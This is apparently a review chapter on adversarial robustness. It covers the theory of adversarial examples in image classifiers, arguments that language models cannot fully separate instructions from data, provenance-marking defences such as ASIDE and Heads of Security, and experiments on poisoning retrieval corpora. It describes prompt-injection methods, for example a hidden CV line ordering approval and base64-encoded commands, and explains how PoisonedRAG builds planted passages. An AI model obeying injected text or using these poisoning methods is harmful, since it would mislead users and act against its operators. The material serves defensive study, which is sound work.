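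1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A change of length 1 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, because two random points in it are about 22.6 apart.

However, images spread evenly over the cube would look like television static. Suppose a class occupies only half the range of each pixel value. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. Two random images of that class are about 11.3 apart, so an attacker allowed a change of 18.4 could replace the image altogether. Real photographs are far more concentrated than this, and nobody knows their density.

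Shafahi and colleagues also show that having more pixels doesn't by itself make images easier to attack. If we enlarge a digit by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, both the image and the change needed to fool every possible classifier become b times longer as vectors. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack than classifiers of digits enlarged to almost the same size (3,136 pixels), with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how we measure a change.

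Geometry can also make a network vulnerable before it has learned anything. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for various image networks with random weights. Useful features of the data can't explain these cases. But training changes the weights, so the proof doesn't show how much of a trained network's vulnerability comes from geometry.

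### Costs in data, computing time and size

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use two round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance √d from it. The noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4). One labelled example, used as the weights of a linear classifier, is enough for 99% accuracy. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are needed. With fewer than roughly that number divided by log d, no learning algorithm does appreciably better against the attacker than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

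The reason is the linear attack from the previous section. A typical point scores about d under these weights. If we average n examples, noise gives each weight a size of about d^(1/4)/√n, and the attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of those sizes, or ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n. This shift stays below d only when n exceeds ε²√d. One example was enough on ordinary data because the noise in the weights mostly cancels there.

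Schmidt and colleagues found an exception when every feature is either +1 or −1. The classifier can then round each coordinate before using it, which erases small changes, and a single example is again enough. Handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding step made digit classifiers more robust. CIFAR-10 was much harder. An adversarially trained network learned to classify the attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. Such a gap between training and test accuracy is the usual sign of too little data.

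Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) also point out, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, that images vary in relatively few directions, which leaves many other directions for an attack. They prove that training on small balls around the training examples uses data inefficiently, although it works if the examples are dense enough.

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. The gap found by Schmidt and colleagues is only a factor of √d, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about the data, a robust classifier can be found from relatively few examples whenever one exists. But their procedure may have to check exponentially many candidates. They then construct a task where this much computation seems unavoidable, by hiding two well-separated groups of points in a few random directions of a high-dimensional cloud so that many of the groups'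 simple averages match those of plain noise. An efficient algorithm can find a classifier that is accurate on ordinary data, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust one. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most training methods do, needs exponentially many averages to find the robust classifier.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption, so its result covers all efficient algorithms if that assumption holds. Both papers show that such tasks exist, but everyday tasks such as recognising cats may not be among them.

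A robust classifier may also have to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. For n training examples with d inputs each, and a model with k adjustable parameters, they prove that L must be at least of order

√(nd / k),

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how closely the model fits the data. With as many parameters as examples, L is at least about √d. To keep L constant, the model needs about nd parameters.

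The proof starts with a single smooth function, whose output in high dimensions is nearly the same for almost all inputs. The chance that it matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with k parameters can represent roughly e^k noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if k is at least about nd/L². The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, that the parameters are not enormous and affect the output smoothly, and that the labels contain noise which the model fits. It would therefore not apply if a developer stopped training before the model fit the noise.

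Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, it predicts 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this discussion "highly speculative", since nobody can reliably measure the effective dimension or the noise. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the law under weaker assumptions, including for examples that depend on one another. He also cites a study of models that remain non-robust however many parameters they have, so size may be necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

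### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training makes the attacker part of the training procedure. Write θ for the network's weights and δ for the attacker's change. The developer looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is again the measure of error. The maximisation finds the worst change to each image for the current weights, and the minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered images. Then the attacker searches again, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

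Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. The search for an adversarial input begins with a random change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. It then applies the fast gradient sign method ten times, in steps of 2/255, and reduces any change above 8/255 to that limit. With these gradient calculations, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

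Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on η and p, ordinary training of a standard type of linear classifier on their toy task gives over 99% accuracy without attacks and under 1% with them. Minimising the worst-case error instead gives an accuracy of p in both cases, which is 95% in the example above. This procedure drops the weak features because the attacker can always reverse them.

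A deep network offers no such guarantee, since ten steps find a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. Shafahi and colleagues report that early networks trained on one-step attacks fell to attacks with several steps, and language-model defences trained on a fixed set of attacks have failed in a similar way. Gilmer and colleagues also note that errors reappear just beyond the distance limit used in training.

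### Certificates from random noise

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's answer on a given input. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for almost any classifier, without analysing its weights. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on each one, and takes the most common class as the answer.

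Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the curve below it. If we know only p_A, we can use the worst case p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

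This works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. The winning class loses votes fastest if its region is a half-space and the attacker moves straight towards the boundary. Even then, after a change of length r, the class's share of the votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half while r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

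Suppose σ = 0.25 and 95% of the noisy copies are classified as a cat. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by just under two brightness steps. The usual benchmark allows eight steps per value, which can add up to a length of 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover every change the benchmark allows. More noise would increase the radius if p_A stayed the same, but it also makes cats harder to recognise, which can lower p_A.

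In practice the operator must estimate p_A from a sample. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.993, which limits the radius to about 0.62. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier that calls a dog a cat can have a valid certificate for "cat".

### What more computing power can buy

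In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best published result at the time. By 2024 the record was 71.07%, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71%, measured against a demanding set of four attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Their network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary networks were close to 100%.

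To find out how far this progress could go, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. They fitted the resulting error with a formula of the form

A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Other terms account for the quality of the generated images.

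The fitted curve for robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion.

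This estimate applies to 2024 methods. The formula assumes the same kind of network and the same training procedure throughout, and a better procedure would change it. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation just by choosing better sizes for the network and dataset. The gap still had not closed by March 2026, when Salvatore and colleagues described neural networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

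### Whether people are a counterexample

Bubeck and colleagues take human vision as evidence that a robust classifier for natural images exists, since people classify photographs with few errors and rarely notice the changes that fool a network. If so, photographs must violate at least one assumption of any theorem that rules out such a classifier. Their example is a proof by Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes that a smooth function generates images from random numbers. Real images may need a function so much less smooth that the proof guarantees only that large changes can fool a classifier, and changes that large could fool a person too.

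The objection is strong against theorems that rule out robust classifiers, but much weaker against the results on data and computation, because a robust classifier can exist and still be very hard to learn.

Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. On this view, human vision gives up some accuracy for robustness. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, present networks may still depend on non-robust features for part of their accuracy.

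Bartoldson and colleagues tested how robust people are by showing three of them the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong. On average the three got about 64% right, and each did at least 21 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. If they would also have recognised every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the fitted curve flattens.

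Using GPT-4's answers as an aid, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An image labelled "horse" might now look like something else, so it makes little sense to call the network's answer an error. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. A sizeable gap remains, but the invalid images mean that 100% on the original benchmark is not a sensible target.

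The human ceiling is a rough figure, because all three people belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The agreement with the fitted curve could also be partly luck, since the invalid images came from attacks on one network. Attacks on a more robust network might have to change the visible object more often, which would lower the ceiling.

The comparison also favours people because the attacks were computed using the network's gradients, and people saw only the resulting images. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so we don't know how well people would do against images designed to fool them.

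## Theoretical arguments that a language model cannot fully separate instructions from data

The theorems about classifiers limit how much an attacker may change an input. Those limits don't fit web pages, so the theory of prompt injection is instead about whether a language model can use a stranger's text as data without ever treating it as instructions. In December 2025, David C approached this question by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an almost thirty-year-old attack that web developers now know how to prevent.

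### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website builds the command *find all orders where the name is "…"* by inserting whatever a customer types between the quotation marks. An attacker types a quotation mark, followed by a condition that is always true. The extra mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command and returns everyone's orders.

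A parameterised query prevents this. The website first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it, which fixes what the command will do. The website supplies the name only after this step. The database compares the whole string, including the quotation mark, with the names on file and finds no match. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type, because nothing in that field can become part of the command.

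A language model computes every token from the operator's instructions and the data, such as a web page, together, so the command is never fixed before the data arrive. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it. The CV has to affect the score for the tool to be useful, but the candidate's experience and the hidden command affect it through the same calculation.

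David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program with permissions that an attacker lacks but can get it to use. Suppose a company's printing program can read every file, and an employee without access to the payroll asks it to print the payroll. The company can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions first. To make the same check, a language model would have to work out whose authority lies behind each part of its input, and it has no dependable way to do so. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

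He writes cautiously that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", but elsewhere in the post he says outright that the risk can't be mitigated. He proves neither claim. His argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out someone building a model that works differently.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove a stronger claim. Their theorem is about decisions such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to a memory. Let s be the operator's text, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning, such as a request in plain English and the same request in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. A model has "semantic-faithful control" if it makes each of these decisions with the same probability after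 s and u as after s and u′, so that untrusted text can affect the decisions only through its meaning and not through its encoding.

The first premise is that trusted and untrusted text share one set of embeddings. A model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table, and the word "write" gets the same list whether it comes from the operator or from a web page. Pant and colleagues found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in collections of system prompts (operators' standing instructions) also occurred in a sample of user messages, depending on which of three models' vocabularies they used.

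The second premise is that a model cannot perfectly recover the provenance of text from such numbers. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.98, they share 2% of their probability. The best guess for any list of numbers is the source that produces it more often, and this guess is wrong whenever the list came from the other source. These errors add up to half the shared probability, or 1%.

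That 1% is an average over typical text, but an attacker would look for text in the overlap. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula for whole sequences that an attacker has chosen. They expect the error to grow with the attacker's computing budget but say they have not proved this.

The third premise concerns attention, the operation through which one position in a sequence affects another. At each layer, the model updates the numbers at a position c with a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on:

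update at c = Σ (trusted j) α_cj v_j + Σ (untrusted j) α_cj v_j.

Here v_j is computed from the numbers at position j, and α_cj is the weight that c gives to j. If any untrusted position has a nonzero weight, untrusted text enters the calculation behind the model's decisions. It is hard to dispute that this happens in a summariser, because it could not summarise a page whose weights were all zero.

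The last premise is that the same meaning can be encoded in practically endless ways, while developers can train a model on only finitely many of them. Correct behaviour on those examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control, and therefore that none can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

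### How much the theorem proves

The second premise is certain only for the embeddings at the input. The word "the" has the same embedding in instructions and in data, so the two distributions must overlap there. After the first layer, the numbers at each position also depend on the surrounding text, including any markers. For these contextual representations, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap their argument requires. They argue that without it a model could not process user input in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because two groups of points can lie in separate regions of a space and still pass through the same later layers.

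The evidence on this assumption is mixed. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell instructions from data using a model's internal activations, with prompts chosen to rule out easy clues such as typical words. Even in ordinary models, the classifiers could reliably tell the two apart after several layers. An attacker might still find text that the classifiers would mislabel.

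Pant and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret this as a sign that the two groups overlap at every layer. But the statistic also depends on the distance between points, so it can be small for two distributions that are close together but share no points.

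The last step of the proof also has a gap. It goes from the fact that training can't guarantee equal decisions for some text u* outside the training data to the claim that the decisions for u* are unequal. But a network trained on a thousand additions may get every other addition right, even if nobody can guarantee it. A guarantee could also come from analysing the finished model, as it does in randomised smoothing for image classifiers, but the premise about finite training doesn't allow for this.

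Semantic-faithful control is also not the same as resistance to prompt injection. A model would have the property if it obeyed every command on every web page, in any encoding. A model that almost never made a forbidden payment would still lack the property if putting the command in base64 raised the chance of payment from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

The theorem doesn't show that a practical attack exists. In a small experiment, Pant and colleagues tried five known injection techniques on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers, which Pant and colleagues accept is not strictly a violation. Better evidence that encoding can change decisions comes from earlier experiments they cite, in which strings with no apparent meaning made models comply with requests they would otherwise have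 refused.

### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, analyse a defence placed in front of the model, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model processes it. They give every prompt a score for how far the model's behaviour departs from what it should be, and count a prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold. They then prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

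- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after the rewrite.

The proof assumes that the score is continuous and that the space of prompts is connected (in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts, such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999, unchanged. Because these outputs approach 0.5 as the inputs do, a continuous wrapper must also leave 0.5 unchanged. Its score is then not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. A wrapper that sent every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 and left the rest unchanged would be complete, but it would jump at 0.5. Multiplying every number by 0.4 would make the wrapper continuous and complete, but would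 change safe prompts such as 0.4.

The failure in this example is tiny. A wrapper that keeps numbers up to 0.5 and lowers larger ones to 0.5 is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged. If real harm begins at 0.6, this wrapper prevents all of it. Bhatt and colleagues advise operators to set the threshold where borderline behaviour is harmless, for instance where the model politely refuses.

Another of their theorems gives a condition under which clearly unsafe prompts remain after the rewrite. Let z be a prompt on the boundary that the wrapper leaves unchanged. Let K be the largest factor by which the wrapper can multiply the distance between two prompts, and ℓ the largest change in score per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. The wrapper can move a prompt at distance r from z by at most (K + 1)r, so it can lower the prompt's score by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. The prompt stays unsafe if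 its score was above the threshold by more than this amount. For example, suppose that K = 1, ℓ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the score rises by 5 per unit of distance from z. A prompt at distance 0.05 then scores 0.75 before the rewrite and at least 0.65 after it. Bhatt and colleagues estimate similar slopes for Llama-3-8B, but for a hypothetical wrapper.

Since ℓ depends on the wrapper, a designer may escape this result by moving prompts in the direction in which the score falls fastest. Bhatt and colleagues tested several wrappers on 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of them unsafe. Only one continuous wrapper both changed the prompts and met the theorem's condition, and it moved them almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three kinds would stay unsafe with this wrapper. Those three did, and 65 others were also unsafe.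 Another wrapper, which could move prompts up to eight steps on the grid, left none unsafe, but the theorem did not apply to it because it was not continuous.

Continuity is an awkward assumption for text because token sequences are discrete. Bhatt and colleagues correctly reply that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, but the boundary point that the theorem then guarantees may not correspond to any text. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must send at least two different prompts to the same result. A filter that replaces every attack with one harmless sentence does this, and they agree that it is not a failure.

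Many common defences fall outside the theorem:

- A discrete filter that blocks everything above a threshold is not continuous.
- An output check examines the model's answer, whereas the theorem covers only rewrites of the prompt.
- Retraining changes the scores themselves. If it brings all of them below the threshold, no unsafe prompts are left and the theorem has nothing to say.
- A system that refuses a prompt doesn't have to find a safe rewrite for it. If it also refuses some safe prompts, it gives up the second property.

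The paper's section on scope excludes discrete classifiers, but its introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the wrapper structure.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The files contain about 360 theorems. A successful check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it doesn't show that real prompts form a connected space, that defences are continuous or that the score measures harm. A theorem can also pass the check even if its conditions can never be met. This happens with an earlier version of the theorem about unsafe prompts, also in the files, which uses the score's steepest slope anywhere, L, in place of ℓ. That version applies only if the score rises faster than L(K + 1) per unit of distance, which is impossible because the score never rises faster than L.

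A machine check is also different from peer review. Neither paper names a journal or conference that has accepted it, and it is unclear whether other researchers have published replies.

### Marking provenance inside the model

Pant and colleagues exempt models that are designed to enforce the separation of instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats such separation, "if attainable", as an open research problem, and notes that developers typically can't provably enforce existing definitions of it. Several groups have nevertheless built models in which the surrounding software labels each token as trusted or untrusted. Someone who writes a web page can't forge these labels, because they are not part of the text.

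The strictest method is a hard mask, which sets some attention weights to exactly zero. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) uses one to stop low-trust positions from drawing on higher-trust ones. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) points out that the model still reads untrusted text under this mask while it generates an answer, and uses a different mask to guarantee that the content of a marked passage has no effect on anything outside it. This blocks the passage's facts as well as its instructions, so a summariser can't apply the mask to the page it has to summarise.

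Other designs let the model read untrusted text but give that text a distinctive form. One of them, ASIDE, rotates each data token's embedding by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and turning (a, b) into (−b, a). Zverev and colleagues, who introduced the method, trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with ASIDE on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions that had only text markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. The table shows the average share of injected instructions that succeeded across four fixed sets of indirect attacks.

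| Test set | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words instruction embeddings instead, one of their models followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself must account for part of the improvement. An older method, which adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding, gave almost no average improvement on these tests. Its mark was perfectly clear at the input but faded in later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes adding the mark again at every layer to prevent this fading.

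Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, but many attacks on it still succeed. ASIDE reliably labels text as instructions or data, but how the model uses those labels still depends on its training.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also mark each token's source at the input, and they add a learned term that strongly reduces attention from the user's and the model's own tokens to untrusted ones. They report attack success rates close to zero on four test sets. However, in their training examples only the injected command was labelled untrusted, while the rest of the document counted as permitted content, so the label marked exactly where the attack was. An operator who fetches a web page doesn't know where an attack might be and would have to label the whole page untrusted, which would also suppress the content that the user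 wants summarised. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with general instructions, so their results don't show whether the model could still summarise such a page.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the model more freedom by letting each attention head learn how much to reduce its attention to untrusted text. Each layer has many heads, which compute separate sets of weights. If a head gives the user's request and an injected command equal weight, multiplying the command's weight by 0.1 changes the split from 50:50 to about 91:9. Other heads can still attend to the page. They train only these factors, which amount to 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters.

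The method was tested against adaptive attackers, which are language models trained by trial and error to write injections that fool a particular target. It was compared with SecAlign, a defence that trains the model's ordinary weights to favour the user's instructions. The table shows the share of attack goals reached, and the "adaptive" rows give the best attacker's result.

| Model and attack | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
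|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adaptive | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, adaptive | 99% | 82% | 1% |

GPT-OSS-20B appeared fully secure against the fixed attacks even without a defence. But an attacker with full access to the model's weights can succeed far more often than the table shows. Shilov and colleagues tuned an automated search against their own defence, and it reached a 50% success rate on the defended GPT-OSS-20B, using about three times as much computation as an attack on the undefended model. They conclude that their method makes successful attacks harder but not impossible.

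ASIDE did badly in their tests. It left GPT-OSS-20B unable to use tools properly, so the model completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, which makes an unfair comparison less likely. Heads of Security mostly kept the models useful, though on one agent test it cut Llama's share of completed tasks from 33.7% to 18.3%. It also led GPT-OSS-20B to report fewer attacks. When the model had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, it flagged 11.0% of those instructions without the defence and 3.1% with it.

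Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not suit every task. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on the developer's web page, and an agent that never follows outside instructions could not do this.

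## Experiments on poisoned documents in retrieval systems

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop planted content from causing errors. If a user asks a RAG system for the capital of Australia, and the system retrieves a planted passage naming Sydney as the capital, the user gets the wrong city when the model answers from the passage as its developers intended. Researchers have measured how often corpus poisoning causes such errors in experiments where they control both the collection and the questions.

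### How a retriever ranks passages

Most of these experiments use a dense retriever, which compares the embeddings that an encoder network computes for the question and the passages. To score a passage, the retriever multiplies each number in the question's embedding by the corresponding number in the passage's and adds up the products. It returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often between 5 and 20.

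Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the embedding of "What is the capital of Australia?" be (0.6, 0.8).

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| States that Canberra is the capital | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| States that Sydney is the largest city | (1, 0) | 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 |
| Repeats the question, then states that Sydney is the capital | (0.7, 0.71) | 0.42 + 0.57 = 0.99 |

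If the retriever returns two passages (k = 2), the false one comes first and the true one second. The retriever scores passages on their subject matter and wording, and a false answer to a question has the same subject as a true one.

### Passages that match many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested whether a single passage could rank high for questions the attacker had never seen. Their attack is a text version of the gradient attacks on images. It starts with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens and a set of training questions. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks a token at random and uses the encoder's gradient to estimate which replacement would most increase the passage's average score on those questions.

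One passage can match many questions because, for m questions with embeddings q₁ to q_m and a passage with embedding p,

(q₁·p + … + q_m·p) / m = q̄·p,

where q̄ is the average of the question embeddings. The search therefore has only one point to aim at. And unless the system scales all embeddings to the same length, doubling every number in p doubles all its scores, which can lift it above passages that fit a question better. When the questions are too varied for one average, the attacker can sort them into clusters and build one passage for each.

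The table shows results for Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions paired with a collection of about 2.7 million passages. Each percentage is the share of unseen questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on another question set | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
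| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The first retriever learned from text without labelled questions, and the other three learned from pairs of questions and matching passages. Training on pairs evidently helps a retriever resist the attack. But with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for at least half of the questions on every retriever.

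The passages also worked on other subjects. Zhong and colleagues took 50 passages built for Contriever with Natural Questions, inserted them into a collection of financial texts, and reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of that collection's questions. But the passages almost never worked on other retrievers. The success rate was under 0.5% between the two versions of Contriever and zero between different families of retriever. Unlike many attacks on image classifiers, these passages barely transferred between models, so they look more like Nakkiran's bugs, which exploit one network's weights, than like features that many networks share. An attacker would need a copy of the target retriever, although many operators use public ones.

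BM25, a traditional keyword search that scores passages by the words they share with the question, returned none of the planted passages in its top results. It may still be vulnerable to a planted passage that repeats the question, since that passage would contain all the question's words.

### Two tests for a planted passage

Most of the passages in these experiments read as gibberish. They would spoil a list of search results, but they can't give a language model a particular false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) sets out two conditions for an attack on the whole system. The retriever must select the passage for the question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its prompt. If a passage reaches the prompt 90% of the time and produces the attacker's answer in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds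 72% of the time.

The two conditions can conflict. An exact copy of the question would have the highest possible similarity to it, but it contains no answer. A plain command to say "Sydney" might change the answer, but the retriever may never select it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. They first write a text that makes a language model give the target answer when it is the only passage available, then add a second text that raises the passage's similarity to the question without changing that answer.

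The attacker can't read the collection or send questions to the language model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's weights and can optimise the second text against them. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't even query the retriever. In both settings, the attacker chooses the target questions in advance and can add a few texts to the collection for each.

The experiments covered eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and three question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, each with a collection of millions of texts. On Natural Questions, the black-box attacker planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. None of the five earlier attacks tested for comparison reached 70%.

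The size of the collection, 2.7 million texts, matters little because the five planted texts only have to outrank the few genuine passages that answer the same question. The model processes only the k top-ranked texts, so if k is 5, the planted texts could make up all the retrieved text in the prompt. The number of texts needed per question is a better measure of the attacker's effort. At five each, an attacker who wanted to control the answers to 1,000 questions would have to plant 5,000 texts. The experiment assumes that the attacker can get them into the collection. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from other researchers that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

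### Why no instruction is needed

Developers add retrieval to a language model because the knowledge it gained in training is incomplete and out of date. Zou and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023. If a company has since changed its chief executive, a RAG system should retrieve a recent article and give the name in it instead of the one the model learned in training. The same reliance on retrieved text leads the system to repeat a false name from a planted article.

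Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attribute the success of poisoning partly to the model's "over-trust" in retrieved text. The false passage has to override what the model learned in training, and it often does. But the right amount of trust is hard to specify. A model that always favoured its training over a conflicting passage would resist the claim about Sydney, but it would also reject every genuine correction. As with the false lunch date, the system would need information about where the text came from to choose well between its training and the passage.

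Zou and colleagues note that existing detectors find injected commands with few errors, but these detectors don't help against a plain false statement. They tried rewording the question and filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, but neither was sufficient. A perplexity filter suits passages like those of Zhong and colleagues, which look like random words, but the PoisonedRAG passages are meaningful sentences.

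### Fewer documents and newer models

*PoisonedRAG* used five texts per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one, and reports better results than existing attacks on several question sets. Using a single text makes the attack less work and gives an operator less to notice. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the question. Their attack, described in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, clusters a sample of likely questions and optimises a small set of texts to cover them all. They note that it depends on how well the sample represents what users ask.

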